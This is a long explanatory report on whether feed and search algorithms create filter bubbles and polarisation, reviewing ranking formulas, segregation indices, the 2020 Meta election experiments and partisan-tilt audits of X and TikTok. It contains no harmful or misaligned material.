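# Policy built on contested empirical claims about algorithms, and its lessons for AI risk

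## What was claimed about algorithms, and what would have to be true?

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by algorithms that select items to suit each user. Eli Pariser, an American activist, popularised the term in a 2011 book. It added to an older worry about echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views like their own, whether through their own choices or an algorithm's. Together, the two ideas became a common explanation for political division. Lawmakers wrote rules against the problem while the research was still mixed, and large experiments came only from 2023 onwards. Some rules on artificial intelligence now raise a similar difficulty because they also rest on claims about harm that researchers dispute.

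### How a feed ranks posts

A feed algorithm is the software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees, mostly by predicting engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, sets out the steps for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers everything these accounts have shared, except posts that break the site's rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500 posts. Other models predict how the user would react to each post, for instance by scrolling past it or opening a link. The system turns these predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes separate software that adds posts from accounts the user may not follow.

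The scoring step is simple arithmetic. In code that X (2026), the former Twitter, released for its "For You" feed, a model estimates the probability of 15 different actions and adds them up:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

X's algorithm gives positive weights to likes, replies and reposts, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted that the company left out the weights when it first released the code in January. The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks higher, though fewer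 people would like it and more would report it.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, most large platforms estimate the probabilities mainly from how similar users engaged with similar posts in the past. The estimates are poor for any single person (on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts) but much better in the aggregate.

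X's formula has no separate term for political opinion. If people mostly like and share posts they agree with, ranking by engagement will promote those posts. If they mostly reply in anger to posts they disagree with, it can instead promote hostile posts from the other side, which is close to the opposite of the filter bubble complaint. We can't tell from the formula alone which happens.

A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Facebook still offers one, and choosing it also removes recommended posts, so the switch changes the feed's content as well as its order. Order matters a lot because users don't see everything in their feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs. A chronological feed also depends on whom the user follows, so it isn't a neutral sample of the world.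 Someone who follows only people of one party will see only that party's posts.

### Sunstein's claim and Pariser's

The older of the two famous claims has little to do with algorithms. Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, published *Republic.com* (2001) before Facebook existed. The book is about consumers' growing power to filter for themselves. *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), an article drawn from the book, gives examples such as Zatso.com, a site where users listed the news topics they wanted, and the TiVo television recorder. The end point of this filtering is what Nicholas Negroponte of MIT called the "Daily Me", a news package the reader has chosen entirely in advance.

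Sunstein held that people in a diverse democracy need to encounter material they did not select and to have some experiences that most of them share, and that free choice may not provide these. Newspapers and the evening news had provided both, despite their biases. Without them, he expected more group polarisation, in which like-minded people who discuss a question tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Researchers had found this effect in over a dozen countries. It happens partly because most of the arguments people hear in such a group support the same side, and partly because they want the group to think well of them and so move towards its dominant position.

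He allowed that the same process had probably strengthened the movements against slavery and for civil rights, so a shift to the extreme is not always a shift for the worse. He proposed mild remedies (disclosure, voluntary codes, subsidies, links between opposing websites) and was not sure that any of them would be worthwhile. In a 2002 review, *Whose Republic?*, Chander objected that the internet also helps people discover the unfamiliar, and that which use would win was an empirical question perhaps nobody could yet answer. Chander added that web filters of the time matched keywords and popularity, and could not sort by political slant.

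Pariser claimed that software had begun to select what each person saw, based on their behaviour. According to Communications of the ACM, he dated the change at Google to 4 December 2009, when the company extended personalised search to everyone. In his best-known example, which he retold for WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, two people searched for "BP" during the oil spill, and one got information about the spill while the other got stock tips. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book, Pariser describes "prediction engines" that build "a unique universe of information for each of us". He grants that people have always favoured media that suit them, but says the filter bubble is new in three ways. Each person is alone in it, whereas a niche television channel has other viewers. It is invisible, because Google does not tell users who it thinks they are. Finally, people do not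 choose to enter it, whereas they do choose to turn on Fox News.

Much of the later confusion comes from conflating these claims with selective exposure, the ordinary habit of choosing sources one agrees with. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-selected personalisation, in which people actively choose what they receive, from pre-selected personalisation, in which algorithms choose for them without their deliberate decision. Only pre-selected personalisation can produce a filter bubble. The paper reviewed the research up to then and found little evidence to warrant worry.

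The distinction is less clear in practice, because a feed algorithm learns from its user's choices and the user can choose only from what it shows. Sunstein's account also changed. In *A prison of our own design* (2017), an extract from a later version of the book, Sunstein described companies such as Facebook as sorting people into like-minded groups. That version kept most of the earlier text, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Pointing at the Wrong Villain* complained. In an interview the same year, which Harvard Law School republished, he still put self-sorting first and declined to say that people had become more isolated from diverse views.

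Findings depend heavily on which of these things a researcher measures. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) covered 129 studies. Those that used computational methods to study homophily (the tendency of similar people to connect) often supported the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of exposure across people's whole media diet tended to challenge it. Both can be right, because a person's Twitter contacts may lean one way while they watch mainstream television every evening.

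### Measuring polarisation

"Polarisation" covers at least two things. Issue polarisation is the distance between the two sides' positions on policy, such as tax or immigration. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. As a sign of affective polarisation, Sablik (2017) reports in *Echo Chamber Dot Com* that American parents in 1960 were much more likely to object to a child marrying across racial lines than across party lines, and that by 2010 the reverse was true. The two kinds can change separately, so voters may come to detest each other while their views on tax stay the same.

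Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A respondent who rates their own party at 85 and the other party at 25 has a gap of 60 degrees. If a change to the feed reduces that gap by 1.5 degrees, to 58.5, the respondent still dislikes the other party about as much as before.

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, to compare results across different scales. If the gap has a standard deviation of 30 degrees in the sample, then 1.5 degrees is 0.05 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person in the middle of the sample past about 2 of every 100 others.

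Every estimate also has a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose an experiment estimates a change of −1.5 degrees, with an interval from −3.5 to +0.5. This is a null result, meaning that researchers cannot distinguish it from no effect, because the interval includes zero. It still rules out a fall of 10 degrees at that level of confidence. An interval from −15 to +12 also gives a null result, but it rules out hardly anything. News reports often describe both results as "no effect".

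### Four links

Critics and admirers alike have described the argument as a chain. Dan Hunter, reviewing *Republic.com*, has Sunstein going from perfect filtering to a fractured communications environment, and from there to group polarisation, cascades of false information and extremism. Goel (2013), in *Popping the Filter Bubble*, gives Pariser's version: personalisation narrows people's worldview, increases ideological segregation and threatens the foundations of democracy. A case for regulation needs one more step, about the remedy. In full, then:

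1. Algorithms narrow exposure.
2. Exposure changes attitudes.
3. The change matters for society.
4. The proposed rule would undo it.

A person who finds each step fairly plausible can easily become too confident in the whole argument. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7⁴).

The word "narrow" in the first link needs a comparison, because a feed might be very one-sided only because the user's friends are, with the ranking adding nothing. In that case, attitudes could still respond to exposure, and a rule forcing feeds to carry opposing views could still do some good, but the algorithm would not be the cause of the one-sidedness. Facebook's own researchers tested part of the theory in 2015. In a reply that Gizmodo republished, Pariser wrote that the effect was smaller than he would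 have guessed and that friends mattered a good deal more. The right test compares what people see under ranking with what the same people would have seen under a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed. Screenshots of two users' very different feeds cannot isolate the effect of ranking, since the users may have chosen different friends.

Even if ranking does narrow exposure, attitudes may not change as a result, and Pariser has changed his mind on this point. Interviewed for The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), he called it "a bit of a naive or a simplistic view" to expect a liberal who saw more of Fox News to grow more sympathetic to conservatives. He said the liberal often sees the most inflammatory item and thinks worse of everyone who watches the channel. He had come to put more weight on relationships than on content. Surveys showing that people with one-sided feeds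 hold stronger views are weak evidence that feeds change attitudes, because strong views also lead people to one-sided feeds. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign people to different feeds at random and compare their attitudes afterwards.

Even an experiment that alters some users' feeds for a few weeks cannot detect every effect of an algorithm, because it doesn't change other users' feeds or the behaviour of the people who write the posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute points to a feedback loop in which American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts won more attention. That change would affect the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing them would not reveal it. Detecting it takes evidence on whole populations, for example from countries or periods in which a platform changed for everyone, but this evidence is harder to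 interpret because other things change at the same time.

The third link is partly a matter of values. A feed might shift thermometer scores by a degree or two without altering how anyone votes, whom they hire or whether they accept an election result. But a small average shift could include a large one among a few people already close to violence. Testing the link requires measuring those outcomes directly, looking at the extremes as well as the average, and comparing the size of the effect with that of other causes of division. Experiments cannot determine how much division is too much, and Sunstein's remark about the antislavery movement applies here.

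A law depends on its remedy working, but most of the public argument did not address whether it would. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points to a 2023 result in which a chronological feed, the obvious remedy for a biased ranking, showed people more political content from like-minded sources than Facebook's ranking did. Other remedies can help with one problem and worsen another. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found in an experiment on Twitter's ranking that ordering posts by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might reinforce echo chambers. A remedy may also go unused if it is a setting that few people open, or come too late to reverse attitudes formed over years. The best evidence would be a trial of the rule as written, with the default and menus the law would produce.

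### The evidence-policy gap

A rule based on an empirical claim is worth its burdens only if the claim is likely enough to be true. The evidence-policy gap is the difference between that required likelihood and the likelihood the evidence supports. Suppose a ban on personalised ranking were worthwhile only if the four links together were at least 60% likely, and a fair reading of the research put them at 25%. The gap would be 35 percentage points. A duty to disclose how ranking works is less burdensome, so 25% might be enough to justify it. Laws can also have other grounds, such as giving users more control over what they see, that do not depend on the four links.

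The gap can also arise when a legislature gives a claim too little weight. If the evidence made a claim of harm 80% likely to be true and a legislature acted as if it were 10% likely, it would leave people exposed to a harm it had good reason to expect. Whether it is worse to act on a weak claim or ignore a sound one depends on the consequences of each mistake.

Neither figure is easy to estimate. Legislators rarely state a probability, so observers have to infer it from what the rule requires. Sparse evidence for a claim can mean that it is false or that nobody has been able to test it properly. Pariser thought the 2015 Facebook study was good science, but he pointed out that Facebook decided which studies the public saw, and that no independent researcher could reproduce the result without the company's permission.

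## Do feeds and search engines narrow what people see?

Researchers testing the first link have measured three things that public debate often treats as one: filter bubbles, segregated audiences and partisan tilt. Audiences are segregated when liberals and conservatives see different items, whatever the cause. A platform has a partisan tilt when its software favours one side for users in general. People who follow only their own party's pages form a segregated audience even without a filter bubble. A platform that promoted conservative posts equally to everyone would have a tilt, but its ranking would not separate the two sides.

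There is strong evidence that audiences on Facebook are segregated, but the evidence for filter bubbles is weak because the measured effects of ranking are small and don't all point in the same direction. Audits of X and TikTok have often found a tilt to the right, but their methods can't establish its cause.

### Two early studies

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), the study Pariser answered, was the first large attempt to measure how much of the narrowing came from the algorithm rather than other causes. It used data on 10.1 million American users who stated their ideology on their profiles. The researchers scored 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, by the average ideology of the people who shared each link. They then calculated how much of this news was cross-cutting (aligned with the other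 side) at each stage between sharing and reading.

If liberals had received news from random users, about 45% of it would have been cross-cutting. Of the news their friends shared, only 24% was. For conservatives the fall was smaller, from 40% to 35%. Ranking then made a cross-cutting story less likely to appear than a like-minded one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. These are relative reductions, so they hardly change the mix: a liberal's share of cross-cutting news would go from 24% to about 22.5%, and a conservative's from 35% to about 34%. Finally, users were less likely to click on the cross-cutting stories they saw, by 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. (The journal's own summary gives roughly 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which doesn't match the text of the paper.)

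Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did, which holds for conservatives, but ranking had the slightly larger effect for liberals. The sample was also unusual because it included only users who stated their politics on their profiles, which most people don't do. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the emphasis on choice had ignored Facebook's friend suggestions and how a site's design steers its users.

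Outside Facebook, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. The data came from a browser toolbar in the spring of 2013. They gave each outlet a score equal to the share of its readers who had voted Republican, and each reader a score based on the outlets they typically read. Segregation was then roughly the distance between two randomly chosen readers. Overall it came to 0.11, about the distance between ABC News and Fox News. It varied with how people reached an article:

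| Route to the article | News reports | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct visit to the outlet | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Web search | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |

News reading through social media and search was more segregated than reading through direct visits, yet it also included more material from the other side. These results are compatible because segregation depends on how far apart readers are, not on how varied each person's reading is. People who go straight to a favourite site see a narrow range of outlets (78% of the sample got most of their news from one publication), but if their favourites are all mainstream, they read news with a similar slant. Search and social media show each person a wider range of outlets, including some from the other side, while widening the differences between readers in the average political slant of their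 news.

Google News, which personalised its results, had the lowest segregation for news reports. This counts somewhat against the idea that personalisation by itself divides readers. But Flaxman and colleagues could not tell how much of the social media figure came from ranking, friends or clicks. The two channels also carried little news at the time. Direct visits made up 79% of the reading of news reports, and only about 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a substantive news story.

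### How the segregation index works

Most later work on Facebook uses an index that Gentzkow and Shapiro adapted from research on racial segregation in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010). They begin with the conservative share of each outlet's audience, leaving out moderates. A person's "conservative exposure" is the average of that share over the outlets they visit. Then:

index = average conservative exposure of conservatives − average conservative exposure of liberals

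Suppose ten conservatives and ten liberals each read one of two sites. Eight conservatives and two liberals read site A, and the rest read site B. Site A's audience is therefore 80% conservative and site B's is 20%. The conservatives' average exposure is (8 × 80% + 2 × 20%) / 10 = 68%, and the liberals' is 32%. The index is the difference between the two, 36 percentage points, or 0.36. It would be 0 if both sites had the same mix of readers and 1 if the two groups never shared a site.

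Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that on American news sites in 2009, exposure to conservatives was 60.6% for conservatives and 53.1% for liberals, which gives a segregation index of 7.5 points. That was higher than for broadcast television (1.8) or local newspapers (4.1) but lower than for national newspapers (10.4). Offline contact was far more segregated, at 18.7 points for neighbourhoods and 24.3 for families. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) also finds that, among Republicans and Democrats whose voter records were matched to social media accounts, local neighbourhoods were more segregated than online networks.

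The index doesn't measure what caused the separation, so it can't identify a filter bubble. It also measures who reads an item, not what the item contains. If conservatives and liberals lived in different towns and read only their own town's news, the index would be at its maximum even if all of that news were entirely neutral.

### Facebook in 2020

The most complete study of exposure on any platform is by González-Bailón and colleagues, who worked with Meta and published in *Science* in 2023. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes its design. The researchers used aggregated data on 208 million American adults and about 640,000 political news links, from September 2020 to the end of January 2021. For each link they compared three audiences: people who could have seen it through their friends, Pages and Groups (the potential audience), people who saw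 it in their feeds (the exposed audience), and people who clicked on it or otherwise responded to it (the engaged audience).

Measured by website, the index for exposed audiences was around 0.35, close to the invented example above and nearly five times the 2009 figure for the web. David Lazer, one of the study's lead authors, said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that the results differ because earlier studies mostly recorded people's visits to websites, while this one recorded what they saw on social media. The comparison is loose because the Facebook figure leaves out users with middling ideology scores and covers only links to political news, which made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on the site. Iyer reports from a companion experiment that, across all kinds of content, about one user in five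 got more than three-quarters of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, Pages and Groups.

Content from Pages and Groups was much more politically segregated than posts from friends. Lazer's explanation is that people keep friends they disagree with but have no such reason to follow a page they dislike. Far more websites and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones, and 97% of the links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false had mainly conservative audiences.

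Researchers disagreed about whether ranking had helped produce this separation. Measured by website, segregation was higher in the exposed audience than in the potential audience, and Michigan Public (2023) quoted the computer scientist Laura Edelson as saying that the result "borders on an indictment of Facebook's algorithm." Messing, who had left Facebook in 2020, objected in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). Counting by website hides differences between the stories on a site. If liberals and conservatives read the same newspaper but never the same article, the index is 0 by website and 1 by article. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted by story, segregation was higher throughout but about the same before and after ranking.

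In their reply, printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that although ranking left total segregation flat, it increased segregation for links posted by friends and Pages and greatly reduced it for links posted in Groups. They added that the cluster of stories with uniformly conservative audiences grew after ranking. So the algorithm did affect who saw what, but Messing was right about the overall figure. Counting by story is also the better method, because a feed selects stories rather than whole websites. According to the study's own discussion section, counting by website understates segregation.

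The 2023 experiment mentioned earlier is the closest thing to a direct test of the first link. Its chronological feed showed people more like-minded political content than ranking did. Across all content, though, ranking showed people more from both like-minded and cross-cutting sources, and less from sources in the middle. According to the figures in Iyer, 53.7% of what users saw under Facebook's normal ranking came from like-minded sources and 20.7% from cross-cutting ones, compared with 48.1% and 18.7% in the chronological feed. Either way, people saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one, which doesn't look like the sealed world that Pariser described.

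This evidence has one large gap. Facebook also recommends friends, Pages and Groups, and these recommendations help determine what content is available for ranking. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* stresses that the 2020 studies did not test them. If the recommendations steer people towards others who share their views, algorithms cause part of the narrowing that researchers attribute to users' networks.

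### The slant of the articles themselves

An audience can be segregated without reading slanted news, so Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the slant of individual articles. They trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score about a million articles that leading American outlets published in 2019. On Facebook, the average gap in slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked on was 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. Scoring outlets instead of articles would have missed about a third of this gap, because partisans often read different articles from the same outlet.

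The articles in people's feeds accounted for 83% of the gap, and people's choices about which of those articles to click accounted for the rest. "The feed" here includes the effects of friends and followed pages as well as ranking, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 2015 conclusion about choice and algorithms. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that if feeds simply contained whatever users' friends shared, the gap in exposure would still be at least 60% of its actual size. The estimate is rough and uses friendship data from the 2015 study. Followed pages, Groups and ranking together account for the remainder, up to 40%, which cannot be divided among them.

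They also used a separate panel of browsing records to compare people who reached news sites through social media with people who went to the sites' homepages. The partisan gap was almost the same for both groups, at 0.52 points for social media and 0.50 for homepages on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. However, homepage visitors who read the same outlet read similarly slanted articles, while social media users showed a gap of 0.12 points even within an outlet, an estimate that was only just statistically significant. A rule that made feeds include more outlets could therefore leave part of the gap in place.

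### Google Search

The evidence for the filter bubble claim is weakest for search, Pariser's original example. Ronald Robertson and colleagues recorded what Google showed volunteers during the American elections of 2018 and 2020, and what those volunteers went on to read. Northeastern Global News reports that the sample was 275 people and about 102,000 search results in 2018, and 418 people and about 226,000 results in 2020. Participants' politics had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news appeared in their results. Their politics better predicted which results they followed.

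According to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*, strong partisans on both sides read substantially more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them, and strong Republicans read more unreliable news than strong Democrats did. They found much of this news in other ways, such as by going directly to a favourite site.

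Flaxman and colleagues found high segregation in what people read through search, but had to leave its cause open. They suggested that users might be producing it themselves, by typing "obamacare" instead of "health care reform" or by picking congenial results. Robertson's volunteers typed their own queries, so slanted wording and personalisation could both have affected what they saw, yet the results still differed little by party. What users click therefore looks like a more important cause of the segregation than the results they are shown. A few hundred volunteers can't rule out bubbles for unusual users or topics, but very different results like those two people got for "BP" do not seem typical of searches for political news.

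An earlier literature review for the Royal Society found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis and concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume. The later evidence is consistent with the finding on filter bubbles, but the segregation in political news on Facebook in 2020 makes the conclusion about echo chambers harder to maintain there.

### Partisan tilt on X and TikTok

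Recent audits have mostly asked whether a platform favours one party. Researchers usually test for this with sock puppets, artificial accounts whose behaviour they control. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* reviews audits from the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. In the largest audit of X it covers, a team at the University of Southern California ran 120 accounts for six weeks and collected more than 9 million posts. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts mostly saw content from their own side. Neutral accounts that followed nobody saw a disproportionate amount of right-leaning content.

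Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 experiments on TikTok. Accounts trained on Republican content received 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other party than Republican accounts did. In Germany, Global Witness found that X and TikTok favoured content related to the far-right AfD even when its test accounts engaged equally with four parties. Democracy Reporting International judged the rightward lean marked on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram.

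X may have favored conservative content before Elon Musk owned it. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) cites two studies from 2022 that support the hypothesis that Twitter amplified such content. Not all platforms lean the same way. In the 2020 Facebook data, Messing found that ranking seemed to show both liberals and conservatives more liberal content than they would have seen without it. He suspected that Facebook was demoting conservative posts more often for breaking, or nearly breaking, its rules.

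These audits are decent evidence that new or neutral accounts on X and TikTok saw more right-wing content during the two campaigns, but much weaker evidence of why. There is no obvious baseline for what an account that follows nobody should see. If right-leaning posts are more numerous on X, or attract more replies, a ranking formula that ignores politics will still show more of them. Sock puppets also don't behave like real users, and some of the samples were tiny. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used 13 accounts, nine of which saw AfD-related content before any other party's.

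Engagement figures for real accounts are also inconclusive. AlgorithmWatch and the DFRLab found that the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, gained a great deal of engagement after her exchanges with Musk, but found no wider rise for her party and no sign that X was suppressing its opponents. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported in a preprint that views of Musk's posts, and to a lesser extent those of Republican-leaning accounts, jumped after Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. They suggested that X might have changed its algorithm. But a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania the same day, which would have drawn attention to Republican accounts however X ranked posts.

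## What did the 2020 Meta election studies find, and how far can they be relied on?

A narrow feed affects polarisation only if what people see changes their attitudes, which is the second link in the argument. The largest tests of that link come from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which also produced the 2023 figures on segregated audiences. Academics and Meta researchers changed what tens of thousands of American volunteers saw around the presidential election. They put some people on chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, cut back posts from like-minded sources, removed political ads, and paid people to leave the platforms. None of these changes significantly affected affective or issue polarisation by the standards the researchers had set in advance.

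These results are good evidence that changing one adult's feed for a few weeks or months, late in a presidential campaign, has little effect on that person's political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about how a decade of ranked feeds affected the country.

### Who controlled what

The first academics on the project were two political communication scholars, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, a body that arranges partnerships between companies and academics, recommended them to Meta. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more researchers.

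The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes the terms on which the academics worked with Meta. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The academics also registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the data, which left them little room to search for a convenient result.

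Meta held the data. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, explains that Meta also wrote the code that turned raw platform records into usable data. The academics reviewed and approved that code, and both sides analysed the results. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. However, nine of the academics who worked on Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) disclosed other ties to the company, such as research grants, consulting or fees.

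### Who took part

Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020, and few accepted. For the experiment on reshares, Iyer reports that 14.6 million users saw the invitation and 193,880 consented, or 1.3%. For the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, Meta invited 10.6 million users, 673,388 clicked, and 52,821 agreed to take part and deactivate their accounts. After the first survey and a check that people used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, 19,857 remained, about one in 530 of those invited.

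The volunteers differed from other users. In the experiment on like-minded sources, 51% had a college degree and 54% were Democrats or leaned that way. They also used Facebook more than most people and saw more like-minded content.

To correct for such differences, the researchers used population-weighted estimates for their main results on attitudes, counting some participants more heavily so that the sample resembles all eligible users. Suppose users are half conservative and half liberal, but only a quarter of the volunteers are conservative. Each conservative then gets a weight of 2 (0.50 / 0.25) and each liberal a weight of about 0.67 (0.50 / 0.75). If a new feed moves conservatives by −0.06 standard deviations and liberals not at all, the raw average is −0.015 but the weighted estimate is −0.03.

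The feed experiments weighted participants by predicted ideology, number of friends, number of political pages followed and days active, among other things, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. If people who answer surveys on Facebook have more settled views than equally active, equally conservative people who ignore them, the experiments will underestimate the effect on the whole population.

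### Three changes to the feed

The table gives the result for affective polarisation in each experiment. A negative number means that the change reduced it.

| Change | Participants | Length | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 40,000 on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Smaller than 0.03 on Facebook, with a margin of about ±0.03 |
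| No reshared posts | From 193,880 who consented | 3 months | Same |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | Same |
| Leaving Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 for the control group | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) |
| Leaving Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 for the control group | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Not significant; the intervals exclude effects above 0.043 |

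The margins for the first three rows come from the economist Tom Cunningham (2023), who compiled the results with two colleagues. The 40,000 figure comes from a report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the chronological feed. Participants who kept the normal ranking spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, so the volunteers were heavy users. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than the average monthly user. The switch therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer's primer puts the reduction at 73%, which appears to be a misreading of the first figure.

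The chronological feed changed several other things at once. On Facebook, political content rose by 15%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while uncivil content fell by 43%. Participants also moved some of their time to other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. Some of these changes might increase hostility and others reduce it, so their effects could have cancelled out. The null result therefore helps judge a rule that would make feeds chronological, but it doesn't show whether uncivil posts, for example, polarise people.

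The second experiment removed every reshared post from the feed, on the theory that easy resharing spreads inflammatory material. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Polarisation did not change detectably, but participants' knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Cunningham's figures. Reshares had carried a lot of reliable reporting along with the dubious material. The loss of knowledge appears in the unweighted sample, so it may not hold for Facebook users in general.

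The third experiment is the most direct test of the echo chamber idea. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, Pages and Groups that shared a participant's political leaning, including posts unrelated to politics. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what participants saw to 36.2%, a cut of about a third. The treatment group still saw an average of 92 such posts per person a day, compared with 143 in the control group.

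Most of the replacement posts came from sources in the middle, though content from the other side also rose, from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants also became more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts they still saw, which offset a little of the change.

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main attitudes after the election, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The estimated effect of seeing fewer like-minded posts was 0.03 standard deviations or smaller on seven of them. On the eighth, how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, it was 0.056, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.111, so if anything people became slightly more consistent partisans. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight outcomes. They also looked for larger effects in particular groups,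 including people whose feeds had been the most one-sided, and none of 272 estimates was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

The experiment only reduced like-minded content. The researchers thought it would be unethical to increase it, given the fear that it polarises people. They point out that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good.

### Leaving the platforms

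The deactivation experiment removed the whole product, including the friends, Groups and recommendations that the feed experiments left in place. Allcott and colleagues offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before election day. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week. Having both groups deactivate at first made their experience of the study more alike, but the comparison between them covers only the remaining five weeks.

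On a typical day in those five weeks, about 15% to 20% of the treatment group still used the platform, compared with nearly 90% of the control group. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on someone who stayed away completely. Since the payment reduced daily use by about 83%, a raw difference of −0.025 standard deviations would become −0.030 (−0.025 / 0.83).

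For Facebook, the estimated effect on affective polarisation was just significant at the 5% level when tested alone (p = 0.049). But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, and 16 tests at that level produce 0.8 false positives on average when there are no real effects. After the adjustment they had planned for this, the result was far from significant. Still, the estimates for both platforms showed a small fall of almost the same size. The most likely value is therefore a small effect in the direction the critics would predict, so "no effect" is a poor description of the result.

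Issue polarisation did not change significantly on either platform. The confidence intervals exclude effects as large as 0.04 standard deviations on both issue polarisation and people's belief that the election was legitimate. However, Allcott and colleagues found that Facebook reduced this belief among heavy users.

Some other outcomes changed more. People who left Facebook became worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 standard deviations. They also seemed to become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Political participation fell among people who left either platform, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change detectably.

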